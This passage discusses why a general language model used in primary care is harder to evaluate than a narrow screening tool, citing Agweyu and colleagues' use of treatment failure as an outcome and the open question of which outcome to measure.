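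A narrow tool is also easier to test. Breast screening looks for one disease, so researchers know which result to count. A language model in primary care might prevent a missed heart defect in one child and an unnecessary antibiotic in another, and no single disease outcome covers both. Agweyu and colleagues measured treatment failure across all conditions, but most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves few failures to prevent. They consider it an open question which outcome to use for such a general tool.
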